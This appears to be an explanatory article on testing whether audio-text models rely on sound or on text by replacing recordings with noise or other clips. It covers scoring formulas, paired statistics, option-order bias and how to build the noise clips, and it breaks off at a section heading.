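# Testing whether an audio-text model relies on sound or on text by replacing one input with noise or synthesised speech

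## Audio-text models and what it means to rely on one input

An audio-text model takes sound and written text together and returns an answer, such as a label for the speaker's mood or a reply to a question about the recording. The two inputs often carry the same content, so the model may use only one of them to answer. A substitution test checks for this. The tester replaces one input, for example by swapping the recording for white noise, keeps the other unchanged, and measures how the answers change.

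Suppose a caller tells a clinic's telephone service "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, and a model that flags distressed callers receives both the recording and its transcript. The words suggest that the caller needs no help, but the voice suggests otherwise. If the model returns "not distressed", the recording may have had no effect, or the tremor may have changed the model's score but not enough to change its answer. An answer of "distressed" wouldn't prove that the voice mattered either, because the model could have learned that people who call a clinic and say they are fine often are not. Distinguishing these explanations requires running the model again with the same transcript and a different recording, then comparing the results.

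Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, found a similar case in real calls between patients and an automated clinical agent. In two calls a patient gave the same reply, "Some of the time", and annotators labelled one frustrated and the other not. A system that reads only those four words must label both the same way, so it gets one wrong. Across 30 calls, the annotators marked 39 one-word replies as frustrated. Five models, given only the transcript, each flagged three or four of them. Context may explain part of that gap, because the annotators could listen to the surrounding turns while the models saw each turn in isolation.

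### How sound enters the model

Most audio-text models follow one of two designs. One is the fusion classifier, in which a speech encoder turns the waveform into vectors (lists of numbers) and a text encoder does the same for the transcript. The model joins the two sets of vectors and passes them to an output layer that picks a label. *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features* (2025) includes the simplest version. A speech recogniser produces the transcript, and a pretrained text encoder called RoBERTa processes it. The system then averages each encoder's vectors over the utterance, joins the two averages and feeds them to a small classifier. *Lessons Learnt* (2025) describes a variant that trains each encoder separately on emotion recognition before training the layer that fuses them. Each branch can then do the task alone before fusion,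 and the fused model does not have to use both.

An audio language model is built on a large language model and answers in text or speech. An audio encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, and a projection layer, also called an adapter, maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents pieces of text. The language model then processes the converted sound and the written instruction as one sequence and generates the answer. There is no separate branch for a transcript. In *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026), the encoder takes audio in 30-second chunks, the adapter is a two-layer network, and the language model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on text alone before being connected to the audio encoder. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same division as deliberate, with the encoder supplying a stable summary of the sound and the language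 model handling meaning, context and instructions.

Knowing an audio-text model's components is not enough to tell whether it relies on sound or on text. Most of the model learned from text, and its audio encoder often comes from Whisper, a system trained to transcribe speech, so both might be expected to favour words. In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the encoder's role by replacing Whisper with encoders trained to reconstruct the waveform, which should keep more of the voice, and training a projection layer for each. Emotion recognition got worse. The smallest Whisper encoder scored 0.444 on macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights every emotion equally), against 0.393 for a waveform encoder of about the same size. The encoders also differed in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

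A words-only pipeline, or cascade, is known in advance to rely on text, because it runs speech recognition first and passes only the resulting text to a language model. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) notes that recognition errors carry through to the answer and that non-verbal cues are lost. The clinical agent that Michael and colleagues studied works this way. A cascade is a useful comparison because an audio language model that uses only the words in a recording will behave much like one.

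### What a recording carries, and how much of it the transcript repeats

A speech recording carries words, prosody (the speaker's pitch, loudness, timing and stress), traits of the speaker such as age and sex, and background sound. *DEAF* (2026), a benchmark for audio language models, tests each of the three non-verbal kinds of information with clips in which it conflicts with the words. One clip has a cheerful sentence spoken in a depressed tone, another has traffic in the background although the words imply a quiet room, and a third has a young boy's voice saying words that suggest an elderly woman. Such clips have to be made deliberately because the words and the sound usually agree in ordinary speech. Sad people tend to say sad things, and kitchen noises tend to accompany talk of cooking. On ordinary recordings, a model that only transcribed the clip and reasoned from the words could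 therefore score as well as one that used the sound.

The transcript duplicates the words, apart from recognition errors. It also gives away part of the prosody, because people tend to stress, stretch and pause in places that the sentence makes predictable. Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, measured how large that part is. They aligned 585 hours of English audiobooks with their text and trained language models to predict how each word sounded. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the words W reduces uncertainty about a prosodic feature P:

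I(P; W) = H(P) − H(P | W)

Here H(P) is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing any text, and H(P | W) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result was above zero for every feature, including loudness, duration, pauses and pitch. The surrounding text supplied 0.48 nats (about 0.7 bits) of information about relative prominence, which is how much a word stands out from the three before it. That was more than twice what the word supplied by itself. Loudness was the hardest feature to predict. A follow-up paper, *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context* (Regev, Ohams and colleagues, 2025), found that a word's prosody also shares information with the words after it, but only with the next one or two.

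Text never predicted prosody completely, and it probably predicts prosody better in audiobooks than in spontaneous speech, such as a telephone call in which someone says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice. The audiobook readers were performing written sentences, and some of the predictive models could see the punctuation that followed a word.

For a substitution test, the overlap between prosody and words matters less than what the sound adds about the answer. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated this for three labels: whether a line from a television comedy is sarcastic, which emotion a podcast speaker expresses, and whether a sentence is a question once the punctuation is gone. Write Y for the label, A for the audio and T for the transcript. Since the audio contains the words, the information it adds beyond the transcript is

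I(Y; A | T) = I(Y; A) − I(Y; T)

The audio carried more than ten times as much information as the text about sarcasm and emotion, but only 2.4 times as much about whether the sentence was a question, since English word order usually shows that. The sound added 0.20 bits for sarcasm, 0.46 for emotion and 0.38 for questions. Text looks weak in these figures partly because Yadavalli and colleagues used single sentences without context and processed the text with GPT-2, an old and small language model. They expect that including the rest of the conversation would considerably raise the text's share for sarcasm and emotion.

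### A transcript or only a question

The information lost when noise replaces a recording depends on what the text input contains, so every substitution test result must be interpreted with that text in mind. If the model has a transcript, it loses only what the transcript lacks: the speaker's traits, the background sound and any prosody that can't be predicted from the words. If the text is only a question or an instruction, such as "How does the caller feel?", the model loses the spoken words as well.

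In the notation above, when noise replaces the audio, the model loses I(Y; A | T) if it still has the transcript and I(Y; A) if it doesn't. Yadavalli and colleagues' estimates put these losses at 0.20 and about 0.22 bits for sarcasm, so the transcript hardly changes the loss, and at 0.38 and about 0.65 bits for recognising questions. For a task such as "What time does the caller want the appointment?", the difference is nearly all of I(Y; A), because the model can answer from a correct transcript but not from noise alone.

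*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight audio language models on MMAU, a benchmark about audio clips, with and without the recordings. The models received the questions and answer options but no transcripts. On the speech items, average accuracy was 67.2% with the recording and 39.5% without it. The recordings therefore helped considerably, but the 27.7-point difference doesn't show whether the models used tone of voice or only the words, because a system that used only the words would also score lower without the recording.

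Whether a model has a transcript by default depends on its design. A fusion classifier normally has one, while an audio language model has one only if the tester puts it in the prompt. Systems that produce their own transcript need some care, because noise added before the speech recogniser corrupts both the audio and the transcript.

### Reliance, encoding and need

Reliance on the recording is how much a model's outputs change when the tester replaces the recording and leaves the text and the model unchanged. Reliance therefore describes the model's behaviour for a particular replacement, task and prompt. The prompt can greatly affect the outputs. When Michael and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to attend to the patient's delivery, it flagged 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word replies from the audio. With the neutral instruction they also used for transcripts, the same model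 flagged 4 from the same recordings.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a formal version for any prediction model. They divide the model's expected error after an input has been switched with that of another case by its expected error on the original data:

MR = e_switch / e_orig

A value of 1 means that the model's error does not depend on that input, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the error. By definition, the replacement must carry no information about the right answer but otherwise be distributed like the real inputs. A recording from another randomly chosen call meets both conditions, but white noise fails the second because no call sounds like it. A model may do badly on noise simply because the input is strange. The ratio also doesn't measure changes from one wrong answer to another, which a direct count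 of changed outputs would include.

A model can encode a property of the sound without relying on it. Researchers test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. On NSynth, a collection of musical notes, a probe on Jo and colleagues' Whisper-Small encoder reached 97% accuracy. The complete model chose the right multiple-choice answer 14% of the time, so the information was entering the model but not reaching its answers.

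Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, found something similar with speech. They synthesised 353 tasks, including mathematics and science questions, in a neutral and a mildly frustrated voice. Seven out of eight models showed no detectable change in accuracy. When asked about the tone of neutrally worded clips, no model called the frustrated voice frustrated more than 3.1% of the time, though human listeners classified the voices correctly in 65.3% of judgments. Yet probes on the encoders of the two open-weight models identified the frustrated clip of a pair 67% and 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Comparing outputs would correctly show that tone made no difference to these two models' task accuracy, but not that their encoders had captured some of it. The lack of reliance on tone is not a fault here, since a caller's irritation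 should not change the answer to a mathematics problem.

Whether a model relies on the sound is also separate from whether the task requires it. Foo and colleagues use the term text prior for how well a task can be answered from its text and general knowledge alone. One MMAU question is about the source of the "moo sound" in a clip, which anyone can answer without playing it. A model might still rely on the recording for that question, and change its answer to "dog" if the tester substituted barking. A model can also make no use of the recording on a question that is impossible to answer without it, and get the question wrong. Fisher and colleagues point out more generally that equally accurate models may rely on quite different inputs, so the properties of a task don't determine which inputs a particular model relies on.

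### Where the method comes from

Researchers were testing models with an input withheld before audio language models existed. In natural language inference, a system must decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that never saw the premise. It scored 69.0% on the widely used SNLI dataset, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. Earlier work on questions about images had found the same weakness. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), a model without the image scored 17.15%, against 19.43% for the best model with it. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported 48.2% from the question alone, against 54.4% for a similar model that also had the image. To reduce the problem, they paired each question,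 where possible, with two similar images that require different answers. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) recommended single-input versions of every new multimodal model. But a baseline trained from scratch on one input measures how well that input alone predicts the dataset's answers, which for text is the text prior. To measure a trained model's reliance on an input, the tester has to keep the model and change the input. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (2021) removed the image or the text from the input to pretrained models, and *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) shuffled one input among the test items. Gat and colleagues found that newer, more accurate models for image questions tended to rely on the image less than older ones did. Audio researchers later applied the same kind of test to recordings, and noise was an early choice of replacement.

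## Setting up the comparison and scoring it

The tester follows the steps in the same order whatever replaces the recording. The first step is to choose a question that can be answered with one number, such as "When the model keeps the correct transcript but gets another caller's recording, how often does its distress label change?" This question specifies the text, the replacement audio and the output to count. "Does the model use the audio?" is too vague because it leaves all three open, and each can affect the result.

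The tester should choose the items before seeing how the model does on them. If the test keeps only the items that the model gets right with the real recording, accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall, so ordinary instability in the answers will look like reliance on the sound. Comparing reliance on sound with reliance on text also requires items on which both inputs carry the answer about equally well. Otherwise a larger drop for text may only mean that the text contained more information. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, checked this balance for a benchmark of models that take video, audio and text together. In the half of the benchmark built from real footage, people given one input at a time recognised the object or event in 94.5% of the videos, 94.4% of the texts and 93.1% of the recordings.

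The tester keeps the prompt, answer options, model version and decoding settings (which control how the model picks each word of its output) the same in every condition. The tester runs each item with the original input and again with the replacement, and records each run as a row in a table with the item, speaker, condition, raw output, extracted answer and whether that answer was correct. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that compares two models item by item from a similar table. It can compare one model under two conditions if the tester enters each condition as a separate model.

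### Four cells instead of two

A small drop in score is hard to interpret if the test compares only real audio with replaced audio. Suppose a model scores 80% with both inputs real and 79% when noise replaces the recording. The model may ignore recordings, or it may be able to work from either input and use the transcript when the sound is missing. To tell these apart, the tester also has to replace the transcript, once with the recording intact and once with the recording replaced too.

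In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SpeechCOMET, a model that rates translations of speech from the recording, its transcript and the translation. They tested it in all four conditions, using recordings and transcripts from other items as replacements. The table shows their results beside those of two invented models that a two-condition test could not tell apart. SpeechCOMET's scores are rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the invented scores are percentages correct.

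| Recording | Transcript | Invented: uses text only | Invented: can use either | SpeechCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real | real | 80 | 80 | 25.8 |
| replaced | real | 79 | 79 | 24.4 |
| real | replaced | 31 | 78 | 8.6 |
| replaced | replaced | 30 | 30 | 8.0 |

Replacing the recording lowers the second invented model's score by 1 point when the transcript is real and by 48 points when it isn't. For SpeechCOMET the drops are 1.4 and 0.6, so the recording adds almost nothing either way. Even the 1.4 may overstate its use of speech. When Züfle and colleagues inspected 50 examples in which the wrong recording hurt performance, they found recordings cut at the wrong places, so the original sound and the translation didn't line up.

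The bottom row gives the floor, which is often above chance. For example, SpeechCOMET still had the real translation in that row, and a fluent translation probably gets a better rating regardless of the source.

The design needs a text input, such as a transcript, that the tester can replace without changing the task. If the only text is the question, replacing it changes the task, and only the first two rows make sense. Each further input doubles the number of cells. Al Nazi and colleagues ran all eight combinations of real and replaced video, audio and text, and found that replacing the text alone lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, compared with 6.1 for the video and very little for the audio. When all three inputs were replaced, they usually counted declining to answer as correct, because human annotators judged that the inputs no longer supported an answer. As a result, accuracy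 measures different things in different cells. A reliance test should avoid this, and it is simpler to score every cell against the original item's label.

### Scores from two accuracies

Write A_real for accuracy with the real recording, A_rep for accuracy with the replacement, and c for the accuracy expected from guessing. Three scores need nothing else:

accuracy drop = A_real − A_rep

text-prior rate = A_rep / A_real

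chance-corrected ratio = (A_rep − c) / (A_real − c)

Foo and colleagues define the text-prior rate for when the model receives no audio. The same calculation works for any replacement, but with noise the ratio also includes any disturbance the noise causes. Two of their models show how far the scores can diverge on the MMAU benchmark, where most questions have four options.

| | Audio-Flamingo-3 | DeSTA-2.5 |
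|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with audio | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy without audio | 60.9% | 28.1% |
| Accuracy drop | 14.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Text-prior rate | 81% | 43% |
| Chance-corrected ratio (c = 25%) | 72% | 8% |

The text-prior rate can overstate how much of its ability a model keeps without the recordings, because it includes points that guessing would earn. DeSTA-2.5 has a text-prior rate of 43%, but guessing would score 25%, which is 38% of the model's full score. Above chance, DeSTA-2.5 scores 40.2 points with audio and 3.1 without, so it keeps 8%. Audio-Flamingo-3 keeps 35.9 of its 50 points above chance, so correcting for guessing changes its figure much less. The "normalized reliance" that Al Nazi and colleagues report is one minus the uncorrected ratio, so guessing distorts it too.

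The corrected ratio is unreliable when a model's accuracy with audio is close to chance. If accuracy with audio is 30% and chance is 25%, getting one more answer per hundred right without audio changes the ratio by 20 percentage points. In such cases it is better to report the two accuracies without the ratio.

The ratio also depends on the value used for c. Foo and colleagues give 25.0% as chance for MMAR, another audio benchmark. *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) puts it at 33.0% and explains that 17.1% of the questions have only two options. If all the others have four, the expected rate is 0.171 × 50% + 0.829 × 25% = 29.3%. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure. The models that Foo and colleagues tested average 56.5% on MMAR with audio and 34.2% without,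 so the chance-corrected ratio is 29% if c is 25.0% and 18% if c is 29.3%. Testers should compute c from their own items by dividing one by the number of options for each item and averaging the results.

### Scores from individual items

Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Let n_ci be the number of items that go from correct to incorrect when the tester makes the replacement, n_ic the number that go from incorrect to correct, and N the number of items. Then

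accuracy drop = (n_ci − n_ic) / N

influence rate = (n_ci + n_ic) / N

The drop in accuracy is the number of answers that become incorrect minus the number that become correct, while the influence rate counts both kinds of change. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave audio language models written arithmetic problems that need no sound and added five seconds of silence. One model scored 79.15% both with and without the silence, yet 10.16% of its answers changed between correct and incorrect. Since its score stayed the same, half of those changes must have been in each direction.

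Published accuracies only loosely constrain the influence rate. Audio-Flamingo-3 scores 75.0% with audio and 60.9% without it, so its influence rate could be anywhere from 14.1%, if removing the audio never turns a wrong answer into a right one, to 64.1%, if the model never gets an item wrong in both conditions. Only the item-level table can narrow this range.

He et al. score each item separately. An item's audio contribution is 1 if the model is right only with the real recording, −1 if it is right only with the replacement (in their case 30 seconds of silence), and 0 otherwise. The average contribution over all items is the accuracy drop, and the share of items with a nonzero contribution is the influence rate. They wrongly equate a contribution of 0 with identical predictions. If the right answer is B, and the model picks C with the recording and D with silence, the contribution is 0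 although the recording changed the answer. A contribution of 0 does mean identical predictions when both answers are right or when there are only two options to choose from.

When items have more than two answer options, a test of reliance should also report the share of items on which the model's answer changes between conditions, whether or not it is correct. López and colleagues use the complement, a consistency rate, which for two conditions is the share of items with the same answer in both.

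A replacement can also shift the probabilities of a model's possible answers without changing the answer it gives, as the tremor in the "I'm fine" call might have done. The tester can measure this shift if the model exposes its next-word probabilities. In *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, Zhang, Li and Du (2026) mixed several sounds into one clip, asked the model whether a given sound was present, and compared the log-probabilities of the two lettered answers. When the clip included a creaking door, Qwen3-Omni-30B gave "present" a log-probability 3.63 higher than the other answer. Deleting the door from the mixture reduced the gap to 2.87, but "present" was still the more probable answer, so a score based only on answers would record no change.

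### How large a difference has to be

Each item appears in both conditions, so the tester should compute the error from the differences within items. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions throws away information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for comparing two models, and they apply unchanged to two conditions. For right-or-wrong scores and a reasonably large N, the paired standard error is approximately

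SE = √((influence rate − drop²) / N)

In an invented test with 1,000 items, a model scores 79% in both conditions, but 10% of the items switch between right and wrong. The standard error of the drop in accuracy is √(0.10/1,000), or 1 percentage point, so the 95% margin is about ±2 points. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.79 × 0.21/1,000), or 1.8 points, and a margin of about ±3.6. A tester who did this would need more than three times as many items for a margin of ±2 points.

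Whether the comparison is paired or unpaired can change the conclusion. Suppose that of the 100 changed outcomes, 62 were losses and 38 were gains, a drop of 2.4 points. That drop is within the unpaired margin, so it could be put down to chance. McNemar's test, which uses only the changed outcomes and tests whether they split evenly between losses and gains, gives a p-value of about 0.02.

The same formula can estimate how many items a test needs. If about 10% of outcomes change, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop requires roughly 870 items, and the same chance of detecting a 1-point drop requires nearly 8,000.

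A drop that isn't significant doesn't show that the recording makes no difference, because the test may be too small to detect one. To claim there is no meaningful difference, the tester has to set a margin in advance and show that the drop lies inside it. *IHBench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, did this with two one-sided tests comparing scores from recordings with scores from transcripts. For six configurations of Google's Gemini models, the differences lay within 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented test with no drop, the paired data would support equivalence within 2 points (the relevant interval is ±1.6), but the unpaired data would not (±3.0).

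Accuracy can stay about the same even when many answers change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of text-only models on a law school admission test, compared results before and after shuffling the answer choices. For small models, 25–30% of items changed, about equally from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so accuracy barely moved.

Testers often run several models with several replacements. Eight models and three replacements make 24 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one will look significant even if no replacement has any effect. Chandrahas applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. In a reanalysis of nine published language model scores, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant after this correction.

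### Related items

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. Twenty clips of one speaker aren't, because a model that handles that voice badly will tend to do so on all of them. The same applies to several questions about one recording. Miller deals with this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring. With d for an item's difference between conditions and d̄ for the average difference, the standard error becomes

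SE = (1/N) √( Σ_groups ( Σ_items (d − d̄) )² )

Miller found that allowing for groups could triple the standard error in real evaluations of single models. If the 1,000 items in the invented test came from 50 speakers with 20 clips each, even a correlation of 0.1 among the differences within a speaker would increase the margin from 2 points to about 3.3.

The result can depend on which replacement is used. If every item gets the same noise file, the result is specific to that file, however many items are tested. Drawing a new replacement for each item, then repeating the test with a second set of draws, shows whether the choice of replacement matters. Zhang and colleagues similarly redrew the background sounds in their mixtures five times for each target sound.

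### Random answers

Many language models choose words partly at random, and a parameter called temperature sets how much. At any temperature above zero, some answers will change between two runs on the same recording. If a model gets an item right 90% of the time, two independent runs will produce one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The tester should therefore run the original condition twice and report, next to the influence rate, how many outcomes change when nothing is replaced. Li and colleagues found that the influence rate of irrelevant audio rises steeply with temperature, but part of that rise would also appear between two runs on identical input.

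The common solution is to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word. Foo and colleagues did this for all but one of their models. This removes the randomness but changes what the test measures. If the model would be right on an item 51% of the time with the recording and 49% with noise, its answer can go from always right to always wrong, while a fall from 95% to 55% can disappear. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce random variation, which seems right for a model that people will use at a higher setting. A test at temperature zero is fine if its conclusion is limited to that setting.

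The alternative is to ask for several answers per item and average their scores. In an example from Miller where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that combining averaging with paired comparison on a coding test of 164 problems reduces the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

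Taking a majority vote over several answers changes the system under test. When Li and colleagues took the majority of eight answers, the influence rate of silence in the arithmetic test fell from 10.2% to 4.3%, and accuracy rose by about six points. These results don't apply to the model when it is used without voting.

### The order of the options

Audio language models often favour particular positions in a list of options. In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) moved the correct answer to each position in turn and found this bias in all six models they tested, with accuracy shifting by up to 24% for Phi-4-Multimodal. The bias matters more when the recording is missing, since a model that can't work out the answer may choose the letter it favours. In the 933 four-option MMAU questions they used, the correct answer was A 38.3% of the time and D only 12.6%. A model that always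 chose A would therefore score 38% without any audio or knowledge, well above the 25% assumed in the chance correction.

Spreading the correct answers evenly over the positions removes this advantage. Each item's options must then stay in the same order in every condition. López and colleagues ran all 24 orders of four options with the audio unchanged. On MMAU, Kimi-Audio's accuracy ranged from 58.9% to 71.1%, with the benchmark's own order at the top of the range. On average, any two orders produced different answers on 31% of items. A tester who reshuffled the options between the real recording and the noise would mistake changes caused by the new order for an effect of the noise.

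If the budget allows, the tester can run each item in several orders, with both recordings in each order, and average the results. The repeated runs of an item then form a group in the previous formula.

### Extracting the answer

A program has to find the chosen option in the model's output before the answer can be scored, and it makes mistakes. Foo and colleagues hand-labelled 185 outputs from MMAU and MMAR whose format was likely to make the answer hard to extract. The benchmarks' official string matching agreed with the human labels on 26.0% of them, and a language model acting as judge agreed on 97.2%. Because these outputs were chosen to be difficult, string matching does better than 26% on outputs in general. For the full test, Foo and colleagues used pattern matching where it found an answer and the judge for the rest.

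In a substitution test, these errors may be more common with one input than with the other. A model that answers "B" to a real recording may respond to noise with two sentences of explanation that end in the right answer. If the scoring program misses that answer, accuracy drops only because the format of the response changed.

Refusals need their own scoring category. *HalluAudio* (2026) includes a question about what the woman in a recording says, although no woman speaks in it. Phi-4-Multimodal replied that it had no audio clip, and Gemini-2.5-Flash asked for the recording, though both had received it. A reply like that after a noise substitution is therefore weak evidence that the model noticed the noise.

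How the tester counts refusals can change the result considerably. Suppose a model scores 75% on 1,000 real recordings. When noise replaces the recordings, it refuses 400 times and gets 360 of the other 600 right. Leaving out the refusals gives 60%, a drop of 15 points, while counting them as wrong gives 36%, a drop of 39. Al Nazi and colleagues exclude outputs that they can't parse, which is harmless if these are few and spread evenly across conditions. Otherwise the two accuracies come from different items and the comparison is no longer paired. It is safer to keep every item in the denominator, report refusals and unreadable outputs separately for each condition, and check a sample from each condition by hand without knowing which recording the model received.

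## Replacing the audio with noise

Replacing a recording with random noise removes all words, voices and recognisable events, so only the noise's length and loudness could help the model answer the question. The noise also serves as an audio input, which some models need in order to run.

LAVCap, which captions video clips using their frames and sound, is one of these. The module that aligns the two inputs needs both, so Ishikawa, Manabe and colleagues (2025), in *Listening Without Looking*, tested the model by replacing inputs instead of removing them. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. The score was 0.805 with both inputs real, 0.697 with a noise image in place of the frames and 0.226 with Gaussian noise in place of the sound. The captions depended more on the sound, probably in part because the human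 captions in the training data mostly describe sounds.

However, noise can lower a model's score more than silence does. LAVCap scored 0.333 with a silent clip, so the fall to 0.226 with noise probably includes some harm from the noise itself. After Ishikawa and colleagues retrained the model on captions of both sound and picture, its scores were nearly the same, at 0.136 with noise and 0.141 with silence. The harm from noise can therefore depend on a model's training as well as its architecture.

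### Building the clip

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, usually scaled to lie between −1 and 1. To make a noise clip, the tester draws each sample independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. This produces white noise, a steady hiss with the same average power at every frequency.

The number of samples is the sampling rate multiplied by the duration. Whisper-based encoders take 16,000 samples per second, so a 10-second clip needs 160,000. Generating the noise at the model's own rate is best, because converting it from 44,100 samples per second to 16,000 removes everything above 8,000 Hz, and with it 64% of the power.

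The noise should last as long as the recording it replaces, as in *CMDAR* (2025), a test with Chinese audio questions. In many audio language models, the length of the clip sets how many vectors the language model receives, so noise of a different length would change the input in a second way. Matching the length does preserve duration as a clue, so a model could still do better than guessing on a question such as "How long does the caller speak?"

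The standard deviation of the samples sets the loudness. Audio engineers give digital levels in dBFS, or decibels relative to full scale, where full scale is the largest value the format can hold. For samples between −1 and 1,

level in dBFS = 20 log₁₀(RMS)

The root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the average squared sample. For noise with mean zero, it roughly equals the standard deviation. A tester who wants the same level for every clip might choose −20 dBFS, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. The limits of −1 and 1 are then ten standard deviations from the mean, so practically no sample reaches them. Some audio tools use a convention that gives readings 3 dB higher.

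Many programming libraries generate Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 by default. About 32% of the samples then fall outside the range from −1 to 1, and saving the clip in a standard audio format replaces them with the nearest limit. The resulting noise is extremely loud and no longer Gaussian.

Another option is to match the noise level to each recording. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Side Neuron Identification and Amplification for Acoustic Perception in Large Audio-Language Models*, gave each noise clip roughly the same mean and variance as the original. They used the clips to find parts of the encoder that respond to real sound, but the method also suits a substitution test because it prevents a change in overall loudness from affecting the answers. A fixed level is better for a question such as "Is the speaker shouting?", because matched noise would still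 be louder for the shouted clips.

Huang and colleagues also fixed the random seed for each clip. The seed is the number that starts the random generator, so reusing it reproduces the same noise. With a different fixed seed for each item, every model receives the same files, but no two items share a noise pattern. Using the same seed for every item would bring back the problem of using one noise file for all of them.

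The model's preprocessing may change the clip before the encoder receives it. Whisper's preprocessing pads short clips with silence to 30 seconds, so a 10-second noise clip becomes 10 seconds of noise and 20 of silence. Some other encoders rescale every clip to the same variance, so the noise level the tester chose has no effect. A commercial voice service may suppress noise or discard anything that isn't speech, leaving the model with something close to silence. The tester can save and inspect the processed input if the model is open, but a test of a closed service measures the whole service and not only the model.

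### Noise tests on general benchmarks

In an early test, Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues (2024) replaced the recordings in the 9,000-question main test set of their *MMAU* benchmark with Gaussian noise. The scores of MuLLaMa and SALMONN barely changed, while those of Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, GAMA and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell considerably. Sakshi and colleagues concluded that MuLLaMa and SALMONN may not always rely on the audio.

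MuLLaMa's and SALMONN's scores could not fall far, though, because they were only 30.7% and 32.8% with real recordings, and guessing gives 25.9%. Low starting scores can't be the whole explanation, because GAMA started at 31.8% and still fell. MuLLaMa's scores by type of sound are a further reason to suspect that it answered from the text. Its developers designed it for music, yet it got 44.8% of the questions about environmental sounds right and only 30.6% of those about music. He et al. later found that other models, when given a silent clip, also did best on the questions about environmental sounds.

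In *MMAU-Pro*, Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a harder benchmark of 5,305 questions, where guessing scores 23.4%. The last column of the table applies the chance correction to show how much of each model's above-chance score remained when noise replaced the audio.

| Model | Real audio | Noise | Drop (points) | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.2% | 30.6% | 21.6 | 25% |
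| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 46.1% | 31.3% | 14.8 | 35% |
| Phi4-MM-Instruct | 38.7% | 34.9% | 3.8 | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.7% | 47.2% | 4.5 | 84% |

The shares are approximate because the scores seem to include several hundred open-ended and instruction-following items, which have no guessing rate. Even so, noise affects Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Audio Flamingo 3 very differently. Their scores with real recordings are half a point apart, so accuracy alone barely separates them. With noise, Audio Flamingo 3 keeps most of its advantage over guessing, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B loses most of its advantage.

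Kumar and colleagues write that all four models "suffer a clear performance drop", and take this as confirmation that the models attend to the sound. The drops are probably not due to chance. The 95% margin is at most about ±2.7 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and ±2.3 for Phi4-MM-Instruct, assuming independent items and the largest number of changed answers that the two accuracies allow. But the drops for these two models are small. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues left the audio alone and had language models reword the questions, which raised Phi4-MM-Instruct's score from 37.5% to as much as 41.3%. That gain of up to 3.8 points is as large as the drop from replacing every recording with noise. All four models therefore do somewhat worse with noise, but the drop is clear only for the two Qwen models.

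Kumar and colleagues also infer that the questions contain "minimal exploitable language cues", and point out that five text-only language models scored only 16% to 33% on the benchmark. The Audio Flamingo 3 result contradicts this inference. Noise carries almost no information about the answer, so nearly all of the 23.8 points that the model scored above guessing must have come from the questions and answer options. With noise, it scored 31 points more than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model on which it is built, which had the lowest of the five text-only scores at 16.3%.

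Part of this gap may be an artefact, since the text-only model scored below chance, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. Audio Flamingo 3 may also have learned which answers are likely from training on many audio questions. Either way, a text-only baseline can greatly underestimate how well an audio language model does without useful sound.

Some benchmarks are harder to answer from text alone. In *CMDAR*, replacing the audio with noise brought GPT-4o Audio, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Omni and a combination of the two Qwen models close to random guessing.

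### Rewriting the wrong answers

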